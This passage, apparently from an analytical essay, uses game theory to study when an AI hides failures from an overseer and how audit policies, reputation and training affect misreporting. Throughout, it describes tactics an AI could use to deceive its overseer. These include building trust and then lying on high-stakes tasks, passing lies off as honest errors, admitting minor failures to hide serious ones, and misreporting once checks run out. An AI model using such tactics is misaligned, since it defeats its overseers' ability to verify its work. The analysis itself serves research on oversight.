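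In the reporting game, raising *P* from 4 to 19 cuts the audit rate from 20% to 5%. The AI still hides 18 failures in every 1,000 tasks, but the overseer now catches fewer than 1 of them. It therefore accepts more than 17 flawed pieces of work instead of nearly 15. The overseer's gain from checking less exactly offsets its loss from accepting more flawed work.

Rewarding honesty doesn't reduce misreporting either. Tsebelis showed that policies that make obeying the law more attractive also reduce enforcement and leave violations unchanged. If the AI earned 0.5 for admitting a failure, the audit rate would fall to 10% and the AI would hide as many failures as before. Changing the overseer's incentives does reduce misreporting, for example by making checks easier. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general rule that when each side tries to outsmart the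 other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

Tsebelis argued that the same equilibrium can arise without elaborate calculation, if both sides compare the results of their options after each round and choose whichever has worked better. The argument may therefore apply even to a language model or a busy user who wouldn't work out the equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with the same kind of mixed equilibrium between a model that solves problems and a model that audits it. Stronger penalties in that game can also weaken the incentive to audit.

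Penalties can also weaken checking when the person who wants it done delegates it. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority relies on an agent to monitor people and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. A low number could mean that few people offend or that the agent hardly looks. If several levels of monitoring would produce the same number, the authority can induce only the lowest, so raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence. A company that relies on an automated checker faces a similar ambiguity if it tracks only the number of misreports caught.

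Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute how far the paradox extends. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better. Because both populations are finite, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group, and nobody reinvents it. Crime is more likely to vanish when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from crime. Intermediate penalties carry the greatest risk that everyone becomes a criminal.

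Ishikawa and Fontanari also found that penalties stop mattering when inspectors are extremely scarce. The outcome then depends on how common crime is at the start, and even a population that starts with little crime can end up with nothing but crime. These results show that the paradox is not inevitable. They may not carry over to AI, however, because an extinct behaviour never returns in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, whereas an AI that has stopped misreporting could start again after further training.

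The paradox also requires an overseer who checks less when misreports become rare, such as a user who stops reading an agent's work after a good week. If a program instead sends a fixed share of reports for testing, Becker's simpler argument holds, and a large enough penalty stops misreporting.

### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced an experiment to test the game-theoretic prediction on people. Rauhut and Junker then ran two experiments with 196 participants. Some participants could steal money that others had earned in a quiz. An inspector assigned to each potential thief could spend 5 points to reveal the thief's decision and earned 10 points for exposing a theft. A thief gained 5 points from a theft and, if exposed, lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low punishment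 and the other with the high one, so that practice would not distort the comparison.

The theory predicted that participants would steal half the time under both punishments, and that inspectors would cut their inspections from 83% to 20% when the punishment rose. Inspectors did inspect less, but by much less than predicted. Theft fell substantially when it should have stayed the same, and the effect on theft was larger than the effect on inspection.

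Rauhut and Junker looked for an explanation by simulating players who had imperfect information about their opponents or whose decisions were partly random. They concluded that people seem to have both limitations, and that punishment deters because people don't follow the strategic reasoning all the way through. The experiment also supports part of the theory, since inspectors and thieves clearly reacted to each other.

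A newer experiment found that enforcers can react in the opposite direction. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 participants into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detecting a theft, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Depending on the condition, the third member, the enforcer or a random draw set the penalty for detected theft. The potential thief knew the penalty but not the probability of detection.

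When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose higher, not lower, detection probabilities if the penalty was higher. When a computer had drawn the penalty at random, its size had no consistent effect on their choice. Higher penalties reduced theft in both cases. Friehe and colleagues suggest that enforcers value punishing an offender more when a deliberately chosen penalty signals that the offence matters.

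This evidence against the penalty paradox is weaker than it may look. Each group played only once, so enforcers had no chance to notice that theft had fallen and monitor less in response, as Tsebelis's argument requires. Inspectors in the earlier experiment had that chance over thirty rounds, and they did inspect less.

Friehe and colleagues also asked the potential thieves to guess the detection probability at each penalty. On average, the guesses hardly changed with the penalty. About a third of them expected more monitoring at higher penalties, another third expected less, and the rest expected no change or showed no pattern. People therefore learned little about their chance of being caught from the announcement of a tougher penalty, even when that chance had risen.

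The experiments suggest that the stable mix does not predict exact rates in people well. Participants responded to their own penalties, although the stable mix predicts they would not. An AI trained on its own rewards might do the same until its overseer adjusts, but these experiments cannot show whether it would.

### Fixing the audit rate in advance

An overseer can escape the stable mix by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when checks find nothing. If it checks slightly more than *G*/(*G* + *P*) of favourable reports, the AI loses on average by misreporting, so it admits every failure. With *G* = 1 and *P* = 4, the threshold is 20%, and at an audit rate of 21% the expected payoff from hiding a failure is 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05.

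In 1,000 tasks, the committed overseer makes 189 checks and accepts no flawed work, for a total loss of 189, or 1 per check. In the stable mix, it makes almost as many checks, but the flaws it accepts raise the total loss to 918. If checks expose only a quarter of misreports, commitment requires an audit rate just above 80%. The total loss is then about 730, compared with about 3,900 in the stable mix.

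Committing to the checks is difficult because they look wasteful. All 189 confirm that the work is sound, so on any given day the overseer would save money by skipping them. If the AI could count on the overseer to do so, it would start hiding failures again, and the stable mix would return. The overseer might guard against this by having a program choose at random which reports to check. The program would deter misreports only if the AI's behaviour reflected the true audit rate, either because it had experienced that rate in training or because it believed what the overseer told it.

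Researchers who study inspections call this arrangement inspector leadership. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain that an inspector becomes a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Avenhaus and Okada considered inspections that can raise false alarms in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992). They argued that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee would still comply if the inspector announced its procedure in advance.

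*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and an inspectee who can count the visits and choose when to cheat. The inspector does better by committing to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, because the inspectee then complies for as long as any inspections remain. But if an AI agent on a long task can tell that its overseer has used up its checks, nothing in the game deters it from misreporting the rest of its work.

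Committing to a fixed level of investigation is sometimes worse than responding to the severity of each offence. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, compare the two policies in cases such as oil spills and theft, where finding the offender also repairs some of the harm. A fixed level deters directly but leads to too much spending on small offences. A responsive policy gives offenders a reason to keep their offences small, so that they attract less investigation. They show that the responsive policy is better when penalties are low enough, because a fixed level then deters little. Commitment is better when the cost of additional enforcement rises slowly.

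Their argument for flexibility assumes that the enforcer sees the size of the offence before deciding how hard to investigate. This assumption fits failures that reveal themselves, like the database errors the user saw after restarting the server, but it fits a successful misreport poorly, because the overseer sees only a favourable report that looks the same as a true one.

### Optimal audits when misreports come in degrees

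The most detailed recent treatment of commitment is *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), in which Das, Yu and Zhang study claimants who may misreport their type to get a larger payment. One of their examples is a US benefit open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. A higher reported type brings a higher payment. The auditor commits to a probability of auditing each reported type, and a claimant who is caught loses at least the whole payment. Das and colleagues assume that if several equilibria are possible, the claimants settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

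In their simplest case, half of the claimants are a low type entitled to 1 and half are a high type entitled to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming to be the high type is 4. Compared with an honest low claimant, one who lies ends up 1 better off if nobody checks and 3 worse off if somebody does. The formula from the reporting game gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, which agrees with their result. Every low claimant lies if the chance of a check is below 25%, and none lies if it is above. At exactly 25%, any mixture of lying and honesty is an equilibrium.

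The auditor's payoff is therefore close to 1.875 just above the 25% threshold, but only 0.25 at the threshold itself in the worst equilibrium. This example has no exact optimum, because the auditor can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% without reaching it.

The cliff is dangerous in practice because nobody knows precisely what a misreport is worth to an AI. Suppose an overseer believes that *G* is 1 and checks 21% of favourable reports. If *G* is really 1.1, the threshold is 21.6%, so the AI hides all of its failures and the cost per 1,000 tasks jumps from 189 to about 4,160. Checking 30% of reports would cost only 270 and would deter the AI until *G* reached about 1.7, so a generous margin adds little to the cost compared with the loss it can prevent. A lying cost would add to that margin by making misreports less attractive at any audit rate.

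With more than two types, the lowest types lie and the highest tell the truth. An AI that had completed a tenth of a task might claim to have finished it, while one that had completed nine-tenths would report that accurately, because its honest report already earned most of the reward. The pattern resembles bluffing among mantis shrimps. This prediction depends on the assumption that large and small exaggerations carry the same penalty. If larger exaggerations drew heavier penalties, the lowest types might no longer exaggerate the most.

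Penalties are more useful here than in the stable mix. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts an auditor who chooses its audit rates well, because the auditor can lower those rates in proportion without changing the behaviour of those it audits. The auditor keeps the savings from auditing less, whereas in the stable mix accepted flaws cancel them out.

Even a committed auditor may choose to tolerate some lies. In simulations with three types, Das and colleagues found that when most claimants belonged to the highest type, letting everyone claim that type was better than running the audits needed to stop the rest. Similarly, in the reporting game, a committed overseer should stop checking once about 99.6% of the work is sound, whereas a responsive one stops at 98%. At 99%, the committed overseer should still check, because it would lose 500 per 1,000 tasks by accepting everything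 and only about 200 by checking a fifth of the reports.

Under this kind of tolerance, unlike in a stable mix, the AI would hide either all of its failures or none on any one kind of task. An observer who combined many kinds of task might see a low overall rate of misreporting and mistake it for a stable mix, when the false reports came from tasks that the overseer had decided not to check.

Das and colleagues also asked whether an auditor would gain by committing in advance to a rule that bases audit rates on how many claimants report each type, instead of committing to fixed rates. They found no advantage when there are very many claimants and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. They assume that an audit always reveals a lie, and leave imperfect checks as an open problem.

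A limited budget makes honesty more fragile. In their model, if the budget covers too few audits, universal lying is an equilibrium under any policy the auditor can carry out, because each additional false claim spreads the same number of audits more thinly. Suppose many copies of an AI complete a total of 1,000 tasks and the overseer can make 190 checks. If all the copies are honest, they send 900 favourable reports and the overseer can check 21% of them, which is enough to keep the copies honest. If they all hide their failures, they send 1,000 and the overseer can check only 19%, which is too few to make any copy stop.

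## The case that tolerated false reports lead to more of them

The escalation view holds that tolerating misreports can lead to more of them, even when the overseer can run many checks. In a stable mix of true and false reports, extra checks bring a rising rate of misreports back down. Escalation happens if this correction fails. An AI might earn trust with true reports and later exploit that trust with a lie that matters. An overseer who has come to trust an AI might stop checking it. Or training might reward the misreports that overseers accept, so that the AI produces more of them.

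### Credibility that is built and then spent

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with uncertain motives. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to know the truth, or an enemy, who gains by misleading the receiver. Senders can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend for a while.

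Suppose an AI reports on three tasks. It would gain 1 from an accepted misreport on the first task, 2 on the second and 10 on the third, and nothing from a true report. The overseer always discovers a misreport afterwards and never trusts the AI again, so the AI can gain from only one misreport. A gain one task away is worth 0.9 times as much to the AI as the same gain now.

| Task on which the enemy lies | Gain at the time | Value at the start |
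|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1.8 |
| Third | 10 | 8.1 |

The enemy therefore tells the truth on the first two tasks and lies on the third. A friend would also have told the truth on the first two, so those reports are no evidence about the third. If the overseer was 90% sure at the start that the AI was a friend, the overseer should still be 90% sure after two true reports.

If every task had offered a gain of 1, the enemy would have lied on the first task, so a single true report would have shown that the AI was a friend. A record of true reports is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest AI would have had a reason to lie in some of them.

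In this example the AI is trusted until the overseer discovers a lie. In Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), the receiver instead anticipates the sender's plan. A board appoints one of two candidates in each of five periods. One is dependable and always worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. If there were only one period, the board would appoint the dependable candidate.

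In one equilibrium over five periods, the board appoints the riskier candidate at least four times. If he secretly prefers the other policy, he hides this for three periods, follows his own preference with probability one half in the fourth, and always follows it in the fifth. The board's confidence in him stays at one in three for the first three periods. It rises to one in two only if he behaves well in the fourth, when he might have done otherwise.

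The board can expect about 4.2 over the five periods from this arrangement, compared with 2.5 from the dependable candidate. An enemy who wants to be trusted later must first be useful, so Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The danger for an overseer is that a low rate of misreporting on early, minor tasks may not continue on important ones.

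### When a lie can pass for an honest error

An enemy can lie more than once if the receiver can't be sure that a false statement was a lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is imperfect. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, describe the sender in that model as a financial journalist who is either always honest or willing to mislead the market and profit by trading. When his advice is wrong, readers cannot tell whether he lied or made a mistake. An opportunistic journalist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without readers ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

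An AI's overseer is often in the same position. The user whose database errors returned after a restart knew that the agent's report was wrong, but not whether the agent had any reason to doubt it. Suppose 10% of an honest AI's reports are wrong, compared with 30% of a dishonest one's. If the overseer is 90% sure that the AI is honest, one wrong report lowers that confidence to 75%, and five correct ones then raise it back to 91%.

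An AI that was wrong one time in six could therefore keep this overseer's trust indefinitely. An overseer who correctly expected dishonest AIs to be wrong one time in six would eventually become suspicious, but would need about 100 reports to go from 90% confidence in the AI to even odds.

A longer record may not settle the matter either. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) describes a sender who wants receivers to act wrongly and chooses messages that a good sender might have sent if the facts were different. Receivers still disagree about the facts even after infinitely many messages.

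Mathevet and colleagues model tolerance more directly. Their receiver learns the truth after every message, but a lie doesn't ruin the sender's reputation, because even the trustworthy type of sender lies occasionally. An opportunistic sender can imitate this type while lying more often. When its reputation is very high, it lies every time the truth is unwelcome, and the receiver still believes it. At lower reputations it lies only some of the time, and in their computations it lies less when its reputation is worse, with rare exceptions. Its reputation tends to decline over time.

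However, the same model partly supports the stable mix. If the sender is patient enough and a better reputation leads it to lie more, it lies at a nearly constant rate unless its reputation is extremely high or low. That rate is the highest at which receivers would still believe it. If the facts favour the sender one time in four, it lies in about a third of the other cases, so half of its favourable messages are false. This can last a very long time, but the sender eventually loses its reputation.

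### Raising the stakes slowly

One reply to Sobel's problem is to give an untested AI minor tasks and increase the stakes gradually. In the three-task example, an enemy prefers to lie now if the present gain exceeds 0.9 times the next one, so the stakes must grow by less than about 11% per task. If they grow by 10%, an enemy lies on the first task, when the damage is smallest, but reaching stakes ten times as high takes about 25 tasks.

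*Starting Small and Commitment* analyses a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. *Starting Small*, an experimental study of a game in which two players twice choose whether to cooperate, also recommends raising the stakes in the second round, but not by too much.

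*Starting Small to Communicate* (Atakan, Kockesen and Kubilay, 2020) found that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the only equilibria of the kind it studies are those in which the stakes rise. The result transfers imperfectly to AI, because in the paper's model only the receiver knows how far its interests conflict with the sender's.

Raising the stakes gradually requires the overseer to commit to a schedule. After a few true reports, the overseer will be tempted to move the AI straight to important work, and a hostile AI that expects this will report truthfully until then. *Starting Small and Commitment* contrasts the quick separation of hostile from friendly partners under commitment with the outcome when partners can renegotiate.

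How fast the stakes can safely rise also depends on the AI's patience, which nobody knows. If an AI valued a gain on the next task at 99% of the same gain now, the stakes could grow by only about 1% per task, and a tenfold increase would take about 230 tasks. An AI that did not discount later gains would keep waiting however slowly the stakes rose. The method also works poorly if a lie can pass for an honest error, because an enemy that lies on a minor task may keep enough trust to lie again on a major one.

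### How trust reduces checking

Trust can lead to more accepted misreports even if the AI has no long-term plan. In the reporting game, the overseer knew how often the AI hid its failures. Suppose instead that the overseer is unsure whether the AI is an honest type, which admits every failure, or a hiding type, which admits none. As before, 90% of the work is sound, and the overseer loses 1 by checking and 50 by accepting flawed work.

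If the overseer believes with probability *r* that the AI is honest, the expected share of favourable reports that are false is 0.1(1 − *r*) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *r*)). Checking is worthwhile only if this share is above 2%, so *r* must be below about 82%. An overseer who is more confident than that stops checking, even though an AI of the hiding type would conceal every failure.

At 90% trust, for example, the overseer expects to lose about 0.55 by accepting a report and 1 by checking it. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected loss is 500 from accepting everything and 910 from checking every favourable report. Accepting everything is therefore better on average, but it carries a 10% chance of losing 5,000 and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

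The threshold varies with the task.

| Change | Trust above which the overseer stops checking |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| An accepted flaw costs 500 | 98% |
| 95% of the work is sound | 61% |
| A check exposes one misreport in four | 22% |

If checks are weak, even an overseer who strongly suspects the AI may decide that they aren't worthwhile.

A careful overseer could notice a problem without checking. Both types succeed equally often and report it, so a confirmed success is no evidence of honesty. They differ only after a failure, which the honest type admits. If the AI never admits a failure, the overseer should become suspicious. Seven favourable reports in a row would lower the overseer's trust from 90% to below 82%. But this safeguard works only if the overseer knows how often the work fails, and an AI could defeat it by admitting minor failures and hiding serious ones.

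Real overseers may not reason this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers relied on a coding agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models also checked a partner's work roughly 60–85% less once the partner had proved reliable, while smaller models adjusted little or not at all. A single failure made them check more again, and trust returned more slowly than it had formed. That reaction would limit escalation if overseers could see the failures, but a successful misreport hides them.

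Less checking leads to more misreporting if the AI was honest partly because of the checks. An overseer who checks often learns only how the AI behaves under frequent checks. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which treats trust as a reduction in monitoring, includes a strategy that cooperates until its partner monitors it less, then defects. The paper compares this to scheming, in which an AI appears to share human goals during training but pursues others once people no longer watch it closely. Trusting strategies still evolved in competition with this one, so the existence of exploiters does not by itself make trust a mistake.

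### Checks that do not decline with trust

The overseer could set a minimum audit rate that does not depend on how much it trusts the AI. If the hiding type responds to incentives, the 21% audit rate from the reporting game is enough to make it admit its failures. The overseer then spends 189 per 1,000 tasks on checks, much less than the expected loss of 500 at 90% trust. By the same reasoning, a committed overseer should keep checking until it is about 96% sure that the AI is honest, instead of stopping at 82%.

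An AI that hid failures out of habit would keep hiding them whatever the audit rate, but random checks at this rate would expose it after about 50 tasks on average.

This policy also depends on commitment, but less so when checks are easier. If a check cost 0.1 instead of 1, even an overseer who decided report by report would keep checking until it was about 98% sure. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models the repeated game between users of AI systems and their creators, similarly advises policymakers to keep the cost of monitoring low.

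Too much checking can also cause failures. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, the agents that kept verifying everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. The study suggests testing how an agent extends and withdraws trust before deploying it, so that developers can reject an automated overseer that relaxes its checks too much.

### Misreports that training rewards

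Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. If a model misreports a failure and an evaluator accepts and rewards the report, the model becomes more likely to misreport the next failure, which gives evaluators more misreports to reward. This training argument doesn't require the AI to plan or the overseer to become less careful.

Suppose evaluators check 10% of favourable reports. With the earlier payoffs, hiding a failure then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, while admitting it earns 0. To illustrate how this advantage could make hiding more common, suppose a model initially hides 1% of its failures and each round of training multiplies the odds of hiding by 1.5.

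| Rounds of training | Share of failures hidden |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A developer who looked only at the first few rounds might consider the rate of false reports tolerable. At the earlier 30% audit rate, training would discourage hiding instead. At a fixed audit rate, the model therefore moves towards hiding either all of its failures or none. A stable mix of honest and false reports would require evaluators to check more as false reports spread.

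The argument makes several assumptions:

- Accepted misreports reach training. If a user accepts a false report in an ordinary session, the model does not change unless a developer later trains on that session.
- The reward depends on what the report claims, not only on the quality of the work.
- A misreport earns more than an honest admission of the same failure.
- Training strengthens the habit of misreporting, and not just whatever else the model did in the same session.

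There is some evidence for the second assumption. The automated judge in Qwen-AgentWorld rewarded assurances of success, and people can have a similar bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate them more often than other people would. But neither finding shows that tolerating a few misreports causes them to keep increasing. Testing that would require experiments on training itself.

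### Rewards that do not depend on the report

A developer can break this loop by basing rewards on tests of the work, so that the AI gains nothing just by claiming success. Similarly, Benabou and Laroque suggest that when truthfulness is hard to verify in markets, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders, which would remove what they gain from lying.

Removing the gain from misreporting doesn't give an AI a reason to be accurate, but a developer could provide one with a proper scoring rule. *The Confidence Game* (2026) notes that such a rule gives a forecaster an incentive to report truthfully. Under one such rule, the AI states the probability that its work is sound, and its score is 1 minus the squared error. An AI that believes the probability is 60% expects a score of 0.76 if it says so, but only 0.6 if it claims to be certain.

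Both methods require the developer to find out whether the work was sound without relying on the AI's report. They depend less on commitment than graduated stakes or a minimum audit rate do, because the developer checks the work during training and the resulting habits can persist when nobody is checking. But if a developer continues to train the model on its everyday work, it has to keep verifying that work too, and it will face the overseer's temptation to stop once the checks stop finding problems.

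## The case that AI misreports are not strategic choices

The stable mix and the escalation view both assume that an AI's misreporting responds, sooner or later, to what the AI could gain or risk by it. An AI might instead misreport for reasons unrelated to its overseer. It might be guessing, or repeating the kind of claim that evaluators used to like. Training might also have made it reluctant to misreport even when nobody checks.

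### One set of weights instead of a population

Natural selection maintains the mix of honest and bluffing animals, but it doesn't act on copies of a language model. The copies all run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. So if they misreport too often, there is no honest variant to spread and replace them.

The randomness in a model's output doesn't make its misreports strategic. A language model scores the possible next pieces of text and usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares this to a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and conceals the trade a quarter of the time, but neither coin flip depends on what concealment would gain.

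Shkolnikov found a similar effect in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each read a record, such as a log with seven warnings, and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and the models sometimes answered falsely even when they had scored the true answer higher. An observer could easily mistake this rate for a stable mix of honest and deceptive signalling.

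A single policy can nevertheless produce an equilibrium mix without choosing at random, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973. He was trying to explain why a player who is indifferent between two options would choose them in exactly the proportions that keep its opponent indifferent too. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can see. Each player then almost always has a single best option and follows a fixed rule, but its choices look random to anyone who can't see the variation. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such fixed rules as the variation shrinks. Game theorists call this result purification.

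Suppose that in the reporting game the AI's gain from an accepted misreport varies evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 from task to task, and the overseer can't see it. The overseer is still indifferent between checking and not checking only if the AI hides about 18% of its failures. The AI therefore hides the failures with gains above about 1.06, which is its best rule if the audit rate is 21% instead of 20%. The overseer can follow a fixed rule too. If the cost of a check also varies evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the overseer checks whenever the cost is below about 0.94, and the AI hides about 17% of its failures.

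Purification implies that misreports may cluster in contexts an overseer could learn to recognise. Suppose the gain is highest on tasks with a deadline. Of 1,000 tasks, about 184 would be above the AI's threshold, and all 18 misreports would come from them. An overseer who worked this out could expose every misreport by checking those 184 reports, whereas 184 random checks would expose fewer than 4. An AI that responds to incentives would then start misreporting elsewhere, while one with a fixed habit would continue on the same tasks.

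Harsanyi's result shows that a fixed rule can produce the equilibrium rate of misreports, but not that a model's rule will come to produce that rate. Something would have to adjust the rule, such as repeated training with evaluators who check more when misreports increase. Even then, the mix of honest reports and misreports might not last. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* models learning in a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs, and finds that the stability of an equilibrium often depends on how those payoffs are distributed.

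### Guessing and pleasing

Many false statements by language models are more simply explained as guesses than as strategic choices. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing reward models for guessing. They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

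Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. When abstaining earns no credit, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores better by guessing, which earns 0.3 points on average.

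The same reasoning could apply to a coding agent that is 30% sure its fix works. If an evaluator gives 1 point for a correct claim of success and 0 for anything else, the agent should always claim success. In the reporting game, an exposed misreport then carries no penalty (*P* = 0), so the audit rate needed to deter it, *G*/(*G* + *P*), is 100%. This training doesn't reward a model for distinguishing reports that an overseer will check from those that nobody will.

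Human preferences can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings inherit the preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. An agent trained on such ratings might overstate its success simply because reports of success scored well during training.

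Guesses like these may still be misreports rather than honest mistakes. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. An agent whose information supports only 30% confidence therefore misreports if it expresses certainty. But the content of the claim doesn't show whether the misreport is strategic. In the classification in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), false claims about confidence or ability can be either.

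Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, then giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. The expected score for an answer given with confidence *p* is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess made with 30% confidence has an expected score of −6.

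This remedy shows that the guessing and game-theoretic accounts partly overlap, because in both, payoffs during training shape what a model says. They differ on whether the model still considers the chance of detection when it writes a report.

### Reflexes and strategies

Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard to establish. They adapt a classification from research on animals:

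- Passive deception involves no behaviour at all, as when a stick insect looks like a twig.
- Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before.
- Tactical deception aims to change what someone believes, as when a poker player bluffs.

An experimenter can distinguish conditioned behaviour, like the dog's, from strategic behaviour, like the poker player's, by changing what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, its whining is probably conditioned.

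Smith and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had learned a reflex than that it planned to conceal its bias. They suspect the same of models that learn to sound convincing to an automated judge, and think it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

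The distinction matters because developers can measure a reflex such as flattery and probably reduce it through ordinary training, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to undermine the measurements.

Identifying a strategy is difficult because it requires knowing what the AI believes and wants. Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of its goals, such as food or safety. They have no comparable knowledge of a language model's goals, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt.

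Many experiments on deception also resemble role-play. In one test, the prompt casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility and must answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that included stage directions. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Its false statements may therefore have been fiction, in which case they would be weak evidence of how it would report on real work.

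Asking a model afterwards what it had in mind doesn't establish whether it misreported strategically. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. Yet the models later named a choice, and their answers varied across the ten options. When the text did contain a choice, the models reported it reliably.

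Equilibrium models might predict AI misreports even if these are reflexes rather than strategic choices, just as they might predict a mantis shrimp's bluff. But training would adapt an AI's reflexes to the risk of detection only if it included checks and penalties for misreporting.

Experiments that change what the recipient knows give mixed results. Shkolnikov placed Gemma and Qwen in the role of an automated trader that has acted on an inside tip and must answer a manager's question about it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager didn't already know about the tip. This suggests that the models were responding to the chance to mislead. But the difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 with negatively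 framed ones.

In other results, concealment looks more like a reflex than a strategic choice. Telling the models to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealing would lose the gains, although Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. The experiments couldn't settle whether the payoff itself affected concealment, which is the question that matters most for the reporting game.

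### Trained honesty as a lying cost

Training could also make an AI reluctant to misreport. In the reporting game, this reluctance lowers the payoff from misreporting by *c*. If the overseer checks a share *a* of favourable reports, the payoff from hiding a failure is (1 − *a*)*G* − *aP* − *c*. This equals 0, the payoff from admitting the failure, when *a* = (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *P*).

The lying cost therefore lowers the audit rate in the stable mix. The share of favourable reports that are false stays at *k*/*L* because it depends only on the overseer's payoffs. The table uses the earlier values, with *G* = 1 and *P* = 4.

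| Lying cost | Audit rate | False share of favourable reports | Misreports accepted per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 16.5 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 2% | 18.0 |
| More than 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the AI is partly honest, the overseer relaxes and accepts slightly more flawed work. The AI has nothing to gain from an unchecked misreport only when *c* reaches *G*, and the outcome is then the separating equilibrium.

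An overseer who commits to an audit rate also benefits from partial honesty. If lying itself lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5, checking 11% of favourable reports is enough to make the AI admit its failures. This takes 99 checks per 1,000 tasks, compared with 189 if lying itself does not lower the payoff.

Training may also make an AI honest in some contexts but not others. Suppose the lying cost exceeds *G* on 90% of tasks and is zero on the rest, and the overseer can't tell which are which. Even if the AI hides every failure on the remaining tasks, only about 1.1% of favourable reports are false. This is below the 2% at which checks become worthwhile, so an overseer who decides report by report never checks. The AI therefore hides every failure on those tasks, and its overall record still looks good.

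### Inflated reports instead of occasional lies

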